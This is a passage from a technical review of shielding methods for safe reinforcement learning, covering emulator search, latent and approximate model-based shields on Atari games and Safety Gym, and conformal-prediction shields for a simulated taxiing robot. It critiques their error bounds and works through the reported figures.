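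The search might even select for such mistakes, because it checks many paths until it finds one that the function accepts. If the function accepts only a mislabelled path, the search will choose it. An unshielded agent would run into the same flaw only by accident.

An easy precaution would be to score the finished games with a second, separately written function, or to have a person watch a few of them.

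### Getting the objects from the screen

Without the emulator, the shield has to infer from the screen both the current state and the rules by which it changes. Some of the pixel-based labelling functions already do a little of this by tracking objects, but each was written for a single property. Look-ahead requires tracking every object that could matter within the horizon.

OCAtari is a tool that lists the objects in a running Atari game and their positions. It can find them by their colors on the screen or by reading where the game stores them in the console's memory. A shield that has access only to the screen can't use the memory method, but an experimenter can use it to check the screen method by comparing the two lists over millions of frames and counting the errors. This kind of check is much harder to do with a street camera.

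Researchers have mostly used object lists to help agents play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) uses OCAtari to remove everything except the objects from the image in 12 games, including Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents with object-based inputs on altered versions of Atari games. These inputs helped mainly with visual changes. The agents still relied on shortcuts learned in the original game when the changes affected how the game works.

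A shield would likewise need to predict how the objects will move, because a correct list of objects describes only the current state.

Game scores are also the wrong measure of an extractor for shielding, because an agent can play well even if a ghost occasionally vanishes from its input. The relevant measure is how often the extractor misses an object. At 15 decisions a second, a five-minute game has 4,500 decisions. The table shows what different error rates would mean if misses were independent (calculated here).

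| Images with a missed hazard | Misses per game | Games with at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | practically all |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.45 | 36% |
| 0.001% | 0.045 | 4% |

As with VSRL's detector, most misses would do no harm, but they would tend to occur in consecutive frames. An object hidden behind another stays hidden for several frames, and both may well be about to collide with the agent during those frames. Even with 99% accuracy, a shield would miss a hazard about nine times a minute.

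### Shields for Seaquest since 2025

Recent shields for Atari have used other approaches. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) returned to a small hand-written model of Seaquest and studied what happens when the model is wrong.

The shield starts from assumptions about the game and guarantees that the agent must meet. One assumption is that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step under water. The main guarantee is that the oxygen never runs out. The submarine must also be able to reach any depth where a diver appears.

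The agents trained in the normal game, which was then changed so that oxygen drained twice as fast once it fell to a certain level. The adaptive shield checks at every step whether the game still obeys the assumptions. If it doesn't, a program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the broken assumption until it fits what has happened. A second program tests whether the guarantees are still achievable. If they aren't, the first program weakens them too, and the second computes a new shield.

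In Seaquest, this procedure kept the oxygen guarantee and gave up some of the depths that the submarine could no longer reach in time. The table gives averages over five training runs. "Success" means the agent met the guarantees remaining after the repair.

| Agent | Success, normal game | Success, changed game | Reward, normal game | Reward, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 19% | 0% | 142 | 0 |
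| Simple hand-written shield | 100% | 1% | 377 | 0.2 |
| Shield from the original rules | 100% | 0% | 224 | 0 |
| Shield from the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | 262 | 76 |
| Adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | 225 | 59 |
| CPO, no shield | 100% | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, no shield | 100% | 100% | 20 | 22 |

The last two agents learned to keep violations rare through their training objective alone. They always avoided running out of oxygen, but they did it by hardly playing.

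A single wrong number in the hand-written model took the ordinary shield from complete success to complete failure. The emulator search doesn't have this weakness, because a copy of the emulator would have used the changed game's oxygen rate from the start. But with a horizon of five steps, the search would have detected the oxygen shortage too late for the agent to surface.

The shield can repair its rules only after observing that oxygen is running out faster, so the repair can save the submarine only if enough oxygen remains at that point to reach the surface.

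Georgescu and colleagues call Seaquest a pixel-based task, but only the agent works from pixels. The shield gets the oxygen level and depth from a labelling function that takes the game state as input, and the method does not extract objects from the screen. The correctness results assume that the labelling function is right.

The other recent shield for Seaquest, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), trains a neural network to predict the game from its images and runs that network ahead instead of the emulator. The network compresses each image into an internal state, and a further output predicts violations from that state without using a list of objects.

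## Shields that look ahead in a learned model of the game

RECREG is a recent version of latent shielding, an idea that He, León and Belardinelli named in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021). The shield looks ahead in the latent state, which is the compressed internal state of a model that the agent has learned from its own experience.

The designer no longer has to write down rules or list objects, but training still requires a labelling function that marks, after every step, whether the agent has committed a violation. The shield learns to predict these labels, so the agent has to commit some violations before the shield can predict any.

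### Predicting without images

A world model is a neural network trained to predict what follows an action. He et al. built on Dreamer, a learning algorithm that trains its policy on imagined runs in such a model.

Dreamer's latent state has two parts. One is a memory, which the network updates at every step from the previous state and action. The other is random and represents what the memory doesn't determine, such as where the next enemy will appear.

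While the agent plays, the network computes the random part from the current image. When it predicts future steps, it has no images, so it draws the random part from a distribution that depends only on the memory. Training pulls this distribution toward the one computed with the image. The network can then predict several steps in a row, and drawing again from the same start gives a different possible future.

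The memory can retain information that a single frame lacks, such as a ball's direction, but it is not guaranteed to retain everything that matters for safety.

He and colleagues added an output that classifies each latent state as safe or unsafe. The shield simulates several runs that begin with the proposed action and then follow the agent's policy, with some noise added for variety. If the share of runs containing a state classified as unsafe exceeds a limit, the shield tries other actions until one passes. If none does, it picks an action at random.

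The latent shield estimates whether the agent's own policy would probably be safe after the action, whereas the emulator search looks for a single safe path. An action can therefore fail the latent shield's test even if a more careful player could still escape, but the shield spends no time on futures that the agent is unlikely to bring about.

The number of imagined runs was small. One task used only 10, with a limit of 15% unsafe runs, so an action could pass with one unsafe run. Even with a perfect model, an action with a 30% risk would pass about 15% of the time (calculated here).

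An untrained shield can also hinder its own training. If the classifier initially marks every state as unsafe, the shield keeps the agent from exploring, and the classifier never gets the data that would correct it. He et al. therefore introduced the shield gradually. In their grid world, it was off for the first 10 episodes, then on in every third episode, then in every second, and in every episode after the 30th. Over the first 100 episodes, agents with this schedule earned more reward than agents shielded from the start.

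### Red squares in a grid world

In the image-based test, the agent sees a grid world as a 64-by-64-pixel color image and has to reach black targets while avoiding red squares. One version uses the same grid every time, and the other generates new ones. The shield looks two steps ahead. The table gives averages over five trained agents, with the emulator search of Giacobbe and colleagues for comparison.

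| Grid | Measure | No shield | Latent shield | Emulator search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Violations in training | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Fixed | Violations per test episode | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fixed | Test reward | 13,148 | 15,067 | 12,468 |
| Generated | Violations in training | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Generated | Violations per test episode | 33.7 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Generated | Test reward | 6,825 | 8,084 | 1,938 |

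The latent shield cut test violations by a factor of 7.5 in both versions. It had much less effect during training, where it prevented only 8% of violations in the generated grids, well within the spread between runs. The shielded agents also received a penalty for every violation and every blocked action, so some of the improvement may be due to the penalty.

The emulator search never let the agent onto a red square, as expected in a deterministic grid. He and colleagues also had each agent's world model predict ten frames from the same start, and the latent-shielded agent's model produced the best images. They suggest that the emulator-shielded agent's model represented unsafe states poorly because that agent had never been in one.

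A second task, in which a car has to stop at the edge of a cliff, gives the agent two numbers instead of an image, but it does involve chance because the actions are sticky, with a probability of 0.1 or 0.5. At 0.5, the latent shield had 0.18 violations per test episode and the emulator search had 0.22. The standard deviations are 0.84 and 1.18, so the difference means little. However, the latent shield needed only a few imagined runs per decision, while the emulator search tried 1,024 paths.

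He and colleagues state that their shield does not guarantee safety in the real environment, and that safety depends on how faithfully the model captures that environment. The slides for a later talk on this work, also called *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, add that model errors compound over long imagined runs, which limits the shield to short horizons, and that it is unclear how approximate the method is.

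### A longer look-ahead and a backup policy

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) addresses both the short horizon and the lack of theory. Its method, AMBS, uses DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, and makes three changes to the shield.

A cost predictor replaces the safe-or-unsafe classifier. It learns to output 0 for a safe state and 10 for a violation, but can output any value in between. This lets the model spread its uncertainty about the timing of a violation over several steps.

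The shield uses a learned backup policy instead of searching for another action. This policy is trained in the same world model as the agent's normal policy, but only to keep predicted costs low. A designer who already has a reliable backup, such as braking in a car, can use that instead.

The third change is a pair of safety critics, networks that estimate the total future cost if the agent continues with its normal policy. They extend the look-ahead without adding imagined steps. If the conveyor belt in the corridor example had 20 cells instead of two, an imagined run of 15 steps that began by stepping onto the belt would end with the agent still on it, short of the acid. But every ride on this belt ends in the acid, so well-trained critics would give the last imagined state a cost close to 10, and the shield could block the first step.

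Before each action, AMBS does the following:

1. It imagines 512 runs of 15 steps that begin with the proposed action and continue with the agent's normal policy.
2. It adds up the predicted costs in each run, plus the critics' estimate for the time after the last step.
3. It counts a run as clean if the total is below a threshold.
4. If enough runs are clean, the action goes through. Otherwise the backup policy chooses.

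The shield never tests the backup policy's action. Goodall and Belardinelli rely on that policy having learned to avoid costs, which it can't have done early in training.

### At least 507 clean runs out of 512

The property that AMBS checks is a form of bounded safety. A state satisfies it if

P(no violation in the next n steps, under the agent's policy) ≥ 1 − Δ.

As with latent shielding, this concerns the agent's own policy, not whether a safe path exists. Goodall and Belardinelli set Δ = 0.1 and n = 30. At a frame skip of four, 30 steps is two seconds of play.

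The share of clean runs is only an estimate of this probability. To allow for an estimation error of η = 0.09, the shield requires a share of at least 1 − 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99. At least 507 of 512 runs must therefore be clean, and the shield blocks the action if six or more have a violation.

The shield is therefore much stricter than Δ suggests. The next table, calculated from the binomial distribution, shows how often the shield would allow an action at different levels of risk in the world model.

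| Violation probability in the model | Chance that the action passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 59% |
| 2% | 6% |
| 5% | less than 1 in a million |

In practice, the backup policy takes over at a predicted risk of between 1% and 2%, not 10%.

The number of runs follows from a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the model is exact, and let f be the probability that the estimate is off by more than η (the source writes δ). It is then enough to sample

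m ≥ ln(2/f) / (2η²)

runs. For f = 0.01 this gives 328, so 512 is plenty.

With a learned model, the theorem allots half of η to errors in the model and half to sampling error. This quadruples the number of runs required, to m ≥ 2 ln(2/f) / η², or 740 runs for 90% confidence. The 512 runs in the experiments give only 75% confidence, although the paper's settings list a failure probability of 0.01. The paper justifies this figure with a similar bound that covers only overestimates of safety, but that would only halve the failure probability, to about 0.13 (calculated here).

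Despite this shortfall, a few hundred samples are enough if the model is accurate, because Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case. If the model's safety probability is within 0.045 of the true one, an action that violates the property has less than a one in ten million chance of producing 507 clean runs.

### A model error of 0.003 per step

For the theorem to hold, Goodall and Belardinelli require the model error β to be at most η/n in every state. With η = 0.09 and n = 30, this limit is 0.003. The model error is the total variation distance between the true and learned distributions of next states, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

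This limit is hard to meet. Suppose the next state depends on whether a button sticks, which happens with probability 0.25. A model that learns a probability of 0.254 has an error above the limit, even if it is right about everything else.

Even a limit of 0.003 is slightly too loose. The proof compares how often each state occurs on average when it should compare whole runs, so it underestimates how errors add up. Suppose the game has a 0.35% risk of a violation at each step and the model has learned 0.05%. The theorem permits this difference of 0.3 percentage points. Over 30 steps, the true risk is 10% and the model's is 1.5%, a gap of 8.5 points, but the proof allows for only 4.5. An action at the edge of what Δ permits would then pass about 22% of the time. Halving the limit to 0.0015 fixes the proof. The example and the correction are this report's own calculations.

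For worlds with a finite number of states, Goodall and Belardinelli give a formula for how many times the agent must have tried each action in a state to learn such a model. They mention grid worlds with four possible next states as a favorable case. With β = 0.003 and 90% confidence, the formula gives about 7.8 million tries for a single state (calculated here), while the Atari agents trained for 10 million steps in total. The formula is conservative, but even estimating a fair coin's probability of heads to within 0.003 takes about 107,000 tosses at 95% confidence.

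A neural network can apply what it learns about one state to similar states, so it doesn't have to learn each one separately. No formula gives the remaining error, so it would have to be measured, and the paper doesn't report a measurement. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may only have to hold in states that matter for safety.

Another theorem covers latent states, for games played from images. If the latent state contains everything that the history of play reveals about the true state, then the model's error on true states is no larger than its error on latent states, so reducing the latent error also limits the true one. DreamerV3's training reduces a distance of this kind, between latent states predicted without the image and those computed with it.

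But both sides of that comparison come from the same network. If the network has learned to ignore small bullets, its imagined and image-based states will agree perfectly, and both will omit the bullet that hits the agent. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the latent state is complete, but a designer would need to check that assumption. DreamerV3 also uses a technique called free bits, which stops the training from reducing the distance once it falls below a set level.

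The theorem does not cover the safety critics. It applies to runs in which the model samples all 30 steps, whereas AMBS samples 15 and uses the critics for the rest.

### When a likely crash counts as clean

The third step of the test, which compares each run's cost with a threshold, also has a weakness. A violation costs 10, discounted by a factor of 0.997 for each step after the first. The threshold is the discounted cost of a violation at step 30, which is 10 × 0.997²⁹ ≈ 9.17. With true costs, the test is exact, because a run without violations costs 0 and any violation within 30 steps costs at least 9.17.

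A predicted cost can fall between the cost of a safe state and the cost of a crash. Suppose an imagined state is equally likely to be either, and the cost predictor outputs the average, 5. The run's total is below 9.17, so it counts as clean. If all 512 runs are like this, the shield counts them all as clean and allows an action that leads to a crash half the time.

This doesn't happen if the uncertainty is in the world model rather than the cost predictor. The world model then samples a crash, with a cost of 10, in about half of the simulated runs, and the action fails the shield's check by a wide margin.

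Small costs can also add up to a false alarm. If the predictor gives every one of the 15 steps a 6.25% chance of a violation, the total reaches 9.18 and the run counts as a certain violation. The chance of at least one violation is only 62%. (The figures in this example and the previous one are calculated from the published settings.)

The problem is inherent to the critics because they estimate an average cost over many futures. If the last imagined state leads to a violation half the time, an accurate critic outputs about 5 at most, and the run passes. A violation after step 15 makes a run fail only if the critics' estimates imply that it is at least 92% likely. AMBS also uses the lower of the two critics' estimates to keep the shield from blocking too much, which makes the shield even less sensitive.

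The critics can therefore detect a conveyor belt that always ends in acid, but not one that ends in acid half the time. For intermittent risks like this, the shield looks ahead one second instead of two. But it repeats the test at every step, so it may still detect the danger once the imagined runs are long enough to reach it.

### Five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five games, using the labels that Giacobbe and colleagues had written for the emulator search. The shield uses these labels only in training. It chooses actions from the agent's screen images, without access to the emulator's memory. The games ran with sticky actions and a frame skip of four, which made the setting harder than the deterministic one used for the emulator search.

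The safety properties for Assault, Double Dunk and Seaquest use rules described earlier, such as not overheating or running out of oxygen. In Assault and Seaquest, the agent must also not be hit. In Enduro, a racing game, it must not crash the car, and in Kung-Fu Master, it must not lose energy or a life.

Each agent trained once on each game, for 10 million steps. The table gives all violations during training.

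| Game | DreamerV3 | AMBS | Change | DreamerV3 with Lagrangian penalty | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | −33% | 16,802 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | −92% | 359,018 | 188,363 | did not converge |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | −21% | 174,217 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | −97% | 567,559 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
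| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | −45% | 64,679 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

(The changes are calculated from the counts and compare AMBS with plain DreamerV3.)

AMBS had fewer violations than DreamerV3 in every game, and far fewer in two of them. Both use the same kind of policy to collect reward, so the shield and its backup policy should account for most of the difference.

The Lagrangian agent, which has no shield, adds the predicted cost to its training objective and gives that cost more weight while it exceeds a limit. In two games, this agent committed more violations than DreamerV3 with no safety measures. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that it needs more tuning. Its limit was also loose. The limit was a discounted cost of about 9, and each violation has a cost of 10, so the agent could commit roughly 27,000 evenly spaced violations in 10 million steps without exceeding it (calculated here).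 In Assault the agent committed far fewer, so it had little incentive to reduce them further.

In Enduro, unshielded Rainbow and IQN agents crashed less often than AMBS. The authors have no firm explanation but wonder whether DreamerV3 is less suited to the game. Replacing the learning algorithm would have reduced crashes in Enduro more than adding the shield did.

AMBS also raised the best episode score from 14,738 to 44,467 in Assault, from 4,860 to 145,550 in Seaquest, and from 97,000 to 117,200 in Kung-Fu Master. In the other two games it hardly changed. Avoiding violations helps the agent stay alive in these games, but Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that safety and reward won't always coincide. A best score comes from the luckiest episode of a whole run, so it is a poor measure of typical play.

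With only one run per game, we can't tell how much of each difference is due to chance. The reductions of 92% and 97% are probably real, but the 21% reduction could easily be due to the random seed.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) tested two of the games in an earlier pilot, *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*. They used the older DreamerV2 with nearly the same shield, again with one run per game and 10 million steps.

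| Game | Violations, DreamerV2 | Violations with shield | Best score, DreamerV2 | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

The shield again reduced violations, by 27% and 69%. In Seaquest, the best score fell in the pilot but rose thirtyfold in the later study. The pilot's unshielded agent also had far fewer violations than the later study's shielded agent, 15,697 against 40,147. These counts aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different versions of Dreamer and somewhat different rules for surfacing, but such choices evidently matter as much as the shield does.

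### One crash every five seconds

The totals are easier to judge as rates. The last column of the next table shows how many 30-step stretches would contain a violation if violations occurred independently at a constant rate. All figures are calculated from the counts for AMBS.

| Game | One violation every | In playing time | Stretches of 30 steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 791 steps | 53 seconds | 4% |
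| Double Dunk | 151 steps | 10 seconds | 18% |
| Enduro | 76 steps | 5 seconds | 33% |
| Kung-Fu Master | 914 steps | 61 seconds | 3% |
| Seaquest | 249 steps | 17 seconds | 11% |

Three of the five games exceed the 10% that Δ allows. In Enduro, the shield only lengthened the average interval between violations from 60 to 76 steps.

These percentages are probably too high, because violations tend to cluster. Every step at which the safety property is false counts as a violation, so a player who stays out of bounds for ten steps adds ten violations. If each crash in Enduro lasted five steps, only about 9% of the stretches would contain a crash.

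The totals also include the start of training, when the model, the critics and the backup policy had learned nothing. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this phase has few guarantees and suggest that training could begin with existing data or expert play.

However, Δ is a lenient standard, because the test blocks actions at a predicted risk of 1% to 2%. With a perfect model, a perfect backup policy and a risk of 1%, only about 3,300 of the roughly 333,000 separate 30-step stretches in ten million steps would contain a violation. Clustering could explain the gap in Assault and Kung-Fu Master if a typical incident lasted three or four steps, but in Enduro it would have to last about 40.

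So at least one part of the shield must have worked poorly in Enduro, or many crashes were already unavoidable when they came into view. The totals can't show which. Researchers could find out by recording the share of clean runs before each permitted action and comparing it with the outcome of the next 30 steps. If violations followed in 10% of the cases in which the model predicted 1%, the problem would be the model or the critics. If violations mostly followed a handover to the backup policy, the problem would be that policy, or a handover that came too late.

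### Robots that have to cross hazards

In the Atari games, avoiding danger mostly improved the score. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which safety and reward conflict. A robot has to reach a series of green goals, and the quickest route often leads through blue hazard zones. The robot receives 64-by-64-pixel images, and its actions are continuous forces instead of button presses.

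Plain AMBS gave very uneven results here. The agent's normal policy trains for reward alone, so it keeps steering into the hazard, the backup policy keeps braking, and the two fight for control. Goodall and Belardinelli tried three ways to give the normal policy some information about safety:

- A penalty critic subtracts expected future costs from the reward.
- A second method adapts the probabilistic logic shields of Yang and colleagues from single steps to longer horizons. It reduces the influence of reward on the training update when an action looks unsafe, and also subtracts expected costs.
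- The third method, based on counterexamples, looks for imagined runs that contain a violation. It reduces the influence of the reward earned in those runs almost to zero, so the policy doesn't learn from dangerous successes.

The table shows violations during training, with the episode return in brackets. Each figure is an average over five runs. Each run lasted 1 million frames for the first and last tasks and 1.5 million for PointGoal2.

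| Task | Lagrangian, no shield | AMBS, penalty critic | AMBS, logic shield | AMBS, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 24,996 (19.2) | 9,354 (17.3) | 13,937 (17.8) | 10,766 (18.2) |
| PointGoal2 | 52,157 (15.8) | 29,720 (10.6) | 30,673 (10.3) | 30,839 (9.2) |
| CarGoal1 | 28,639 (11.2) | 11,423 (8.9) | 13,236 (5.9) | 14,500 (6.0) |

All three versions had 41% to 63% fewer violations than the Lagrangian baseline. The 95% confidence intervals of AMBS and the baseline don't overlap in any task, which makes this better evidence than the single Atari runs. The return was also lower than the baseline's, by 5% to 10% in the easiest task and by up to almost half in the others. Goodall and Belardinelli think their agents might catch up with longer training, but say this needs more investigation. In runs of 10 million frames on PointGoal1, the versions with the logic shield and with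 counterexamples came close to the baseline's return, but the version with the simple penalty critic became unstable.

Violations remained frequent. The best agent in PointGoal2 had one every 50 frames, although each frame a robot spends in a hazard zone counts as a separate violation.

The 2024 paper also restates the theorem with a different measure of model error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which suits continuous states better. This divergence must be at most η²/(2n²), or 0.0000045 with the same settings. By a standard inequality, that implies β ≤ 0.0015, which is half the earlier limit and the value that the earlier theorem should have had (calculated here). The authors again report no measurement of the error. They point out that other researchers have worked out how much data is enough for some simple kinds of systems. Those systems do not include world models trained on images.

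### Guarantees that depend on the amount of data

Recent work has tried to derive a guarantee from the data. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and colleagues observe in 2026 that shields based on learned models generally lack a guarantee of how reliable they are after a given number of samples, typically because they use imagined runs or learned latent states. Their own shield, which plans for the worst value in a range of probabilities, has such a guarantee because it counts how often each transition has occurred in a finite description of the environment.

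Counting is hard to apply to AMBS. The memory in its latent state consists of continuous numbers that depend on the whole history of play, so the same state practically never occurs twice, leaving no repeats to count. A designer could group similar latent states, but would have to show that states in the same group are equally dangerous.

Heck and colleagues also discuss shields that learn their safety model during training. Some of these shields build a small automaton from the agent's experience instead of a neural network. Heck and colleagues write that such models could be combined with their own shields to give provable safety if formal guarantees on the model's accuracy are available.

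Wrong labels would remain a problem even if the dynamics model were accurate. According to the slides on latent shielding, the Atari experiments assume perfect state labels, whereas real sensors are noisy. A robot has no emulator to report collisions, so it has to detect them with its own sensors. If the sensors miss some collisions, the cost predictor learns to predict too few.

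## Shields that use a measured camera error rate

VSRL assumes a bound on its detector's errors that nobody can verify. A detector's error rate on labelled test images is easy to measure, though, and several recent shields are built on that measurement. They extend earlier work on agents that see only part of their state, which assumes the designer knows exactly which observations each state can produce.

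### Keeping a list of possible states

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) built a shield that keeps a list of every state the environment could be in. Each time the agent acts, the shield replaces every state on the list with all its possible successors, then removes those that could not have produced the new observation. It allows an action only if the agent can still stay safe whichever list results.

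When cells 1 and 2 of the corridor look the same, a shield with a list can still allow "right" in cell 1 and block it in cell 2. If the agent started in cell 0 and went right once, the list contains only cell 1, so the shield allows a second step to the right. The list then contains only cell 2, and the shield blocks "right".

The update requires a model of which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities. If the shield only has to avoid forbidden states, the model may include transitions that never happen. But such a shield can leave the agent with no permitted action, so Carr and colleagues also require that the goal stay reachable. The model must then contain exactly the transitions that can occur.

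Agents were trained in six small grid worlds for 5,000 episodes each, and at most one violation was counted per episode. Without a shield, an average of 3,153 training episodes contained a violation, and with the shield none did. In another test, the shield was removed after the first 1,000 episodes. Removing it suddenly led to 1,867 violations, while gradually lowering the probability of applying it led to 27.

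This method doesn't work with a camera, because the designer would have to specify which images each state can produce, and the same spot on a road looks different with every change in light or weather. The designer could instead treat the output of an image classifier as the observation, since it has only a few possible values. But a classifier will occasionally confuse almost any two states, and the list of possible states doesn't record that a confusion is rare. The list soon fills up with states that require opposite actions, and the shield blocks every action.

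### A prediction set for each image

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, leave unlikely states off the list and control how often this is a mistake. They use conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's single guess into a prediction set, a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability 1 − α. The standard procedure is as follows:

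1. Set aside some labelled images that the network did not train on.
2. Give each of them a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
3. Choose a threshold that a share of about 1 − α of these scores do not exceed.
4. For a new image, include every state whose score would be at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are 99 calibration images and one new image, all drawn the same way. The new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. If the threshold is the 95th-lowest calibration score, the new score exceeds it only if it ranks in the top five, a 5% chance. The set therefore misses the true state at most 5% of the time.

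This argument holds even for a poor network, which still gets 95% coverage but with larger sets. The probabilistic logic shield instead relies directly on the network's probabilities.

Scarbro and colleagues first compute an ordinary shield for an agent that knows its exact state. The new shield allows an action only if the ordinary one allows it in every state of the prediction set. In the corridor, an agent in cell 1 may go right if a sharp image gives the set {1}, but not if a blurred image gives {1, 2}.

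Coverage is an average over all images, so it can hide a weakness in the states that matter most. For example, a network could have perfect coverage on the 90% of images taken near the middle of a road but only 50% coverage on those taken at the edge. Its overall coverage would still be 95%.

### A robot on a simulated taxiway

In the paper's case study, a plane must follow the center line of a taxiway. A small wheeled robot in a simulator stands in for the plane. Scarbro and colleagues placed the robot at random on the taxiway and saved 5,500 rendered camera images, each with the robot's true position and heading. They used 825 of these images for calibration, another 825 for testing and the rest for training and validation.

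The network assigns each image to one of 15 states, which combine five positions across the taxiway with three headings. The plane fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far from the center line.

The paper doesn't report the network's accuracy. The training procedure mirrors images at random to add variety. Mirroring moves a plane from the left of the line to the right, so the labels have to change too, but the paper doesn't mention changing them. If they stayed the same, the network would have learned to confuse left and right.

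Scarbro and colleagues counted how often each true state led to each prediction set in the test images, and used these frequencies, instead of images, as the probabilities in the safety calculation. They then calculated the chance of failure over runs of up to 30 steps with PRISM, a program that analyzes probabilistic models. The calculation assumes that errors in successive images are independent given the true state. There are also only about 55 test images per state, so an error with a true rate of 5% has a 6% chance of never appearing among them (this report's calculation).

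They tested coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, and compared them with an ordinary shield that trusts the network's best guess. The failure probabilities are plotted as curves but not given as numbers in the text. According to the description, the prediction sets generally made failures less likely, and higher coverage reduced them further. The plane also completed more runs with 95% coverage than with the ordinary shield, but it completed fewer with higher coverage because it was very likely to get stuck.

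### When no action is left

The shield blocks every action when none is safe in all states of the prediction set. Suppose the set contains two states. In one, the plane is at the left edge and pointing left, so it has to steer right. In the other, it is already pointing right, and steering further right would count as a failure. The shield blocks all three commands, including "straight", which would take the plane off the left edge in the first state.

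Adding states to a set can only remove permitted actions, so higher coverage leads to more stuck runs, in which the shield permits no action. PRISM counts a stuck run as finished. A real plane could stop, take another picture or call a human operator, but Scarbro and colleagues don't study these options. A video game continues even when the shield permits no action, so an Atari agent would need some other fallback.

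According to the paper, the ordinary shield allows at least one action in every state. This doesn't fit the published model if the shield looks five steps ahead, as stated. Each command has a 10% chance of coming out as one of the other two. When the plane is at the left edge and pointing left, even the best command therefore has a 10% risk of immediate failure. The next decision raises the total to at least 14.5%, which is above the strictest limit in the experiments, 10%. The claim does fit a shield that looks only one decision ahead. That may be what the program did, since the model uses five internal steps for each decision. (These figures are calculated from the published code.)

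### From a limit per decision to a whole run

Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for whole runs, but only for a shield that always knows the true state. That shield uses a fixed limit Δ on the risk of each action (the source writes λ) instead of a relative threshold. If the run starts in a state where the shield allows some action, and the shield never runs out of actions, the probability of a violation within N steps is at most

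1 − (1 − Δ)ᴺ.

This is because an allowed action causes an immediate violation with probability at most Δ, so the agent survives each step with probability at least 1 − Δ. The table shows the bound calculated from the formula for several limits.

| Limit per decision (Δ) | Bound for 30 steps | Bound for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | practically 100% |
| 0.01 | 26% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 3% | 10% |
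| 0.0001 | 0.3% | 1% |

A limit of 1% per decision permits a 63% chance of a violation over 100 steps. The taxiing experiments used limits of 10%, 20% and 30%, at which the bound guarantees almost nothing, even with perfect perception.

No better bound exists without further assumptions. If at every step the only available action has a probability Δ of causing a violation, the true risk equals the bound. A longer look-ahead doesn't lower the bound, although it may help in a particular environment.

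The assumption that the shield never runs out of actions can also fail with perfect perception. In an invented example, Δ is 10%, and an action has a 99% chance of leading to a state where every option has a 10.1% risk and a 1% chance of leading to complete safety. The action's risk is 0.99 × 10.1%, just under 10%, so the shield allows it, and 99% of the time the agent reaches a state where the shield blocks everything. Scarbro and colleagues prove that, in general, nothing limits the probability of getting stuck in this way.

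### A hundred images in a row

The chance of at least one miss also grows with the number of images. If misses were independent, a shield with 95% coverage per image would have a correct set for all of 100 consecutive images only 0.6% of the time. With 99.5% coverage, the figure is 61%.

Real misses tend to cluster, which can reduce the number of runs affected. If all the misses fell into 5% of the runs, the other 95% would have none, but the coverage per image would be the same as if the misses were spread evenly. Conformal prediction doesn't show how the misses are distributed across runs. A miss also doesn't always lead to a failure, because the chosen action may still be safe in the true state.

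Another problem, which Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge, is that conformal prediction requires new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The calibration images came from random positions, but a shielded plane visits positions that depend on its policy and on the shield.

Suppose the sets miss the true state in 2% of images from the middle of the taxiway and in 20% of those from the edge. If one calibration image in six comes from the edge, the overall miss rate is 5%, as promised. For a plane that spends half its time at the edge, it is 11%. (The numbers are invented.)

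Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shielded agent, recalibrating and repeating the process, but leave this for later work. They have therefore not proved a guarantee for the shield that works from images, although they refer to "local safety" in the abstract. They hope to guarantee only that a sufficiently safe path probably exists after the chosen action, provided that perception is perfect from then on.

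In related work, *Perceive with Confidence* presents a calibration method for robot navigation that is designed to remain valid when the robot visits different states. *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* (Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu, 2026) applies conformal prediction to image segmentation that marks hazardous regions, and uses the result in safe reinforcement learning.

### Error rates as ranges

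How often a plane is at the edge of the taxiway depends on its policy. How often the network misreads an image taken there depends much less on it. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, therefore measure separate error rates for each state. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP whose state the agent can't observe directly.)

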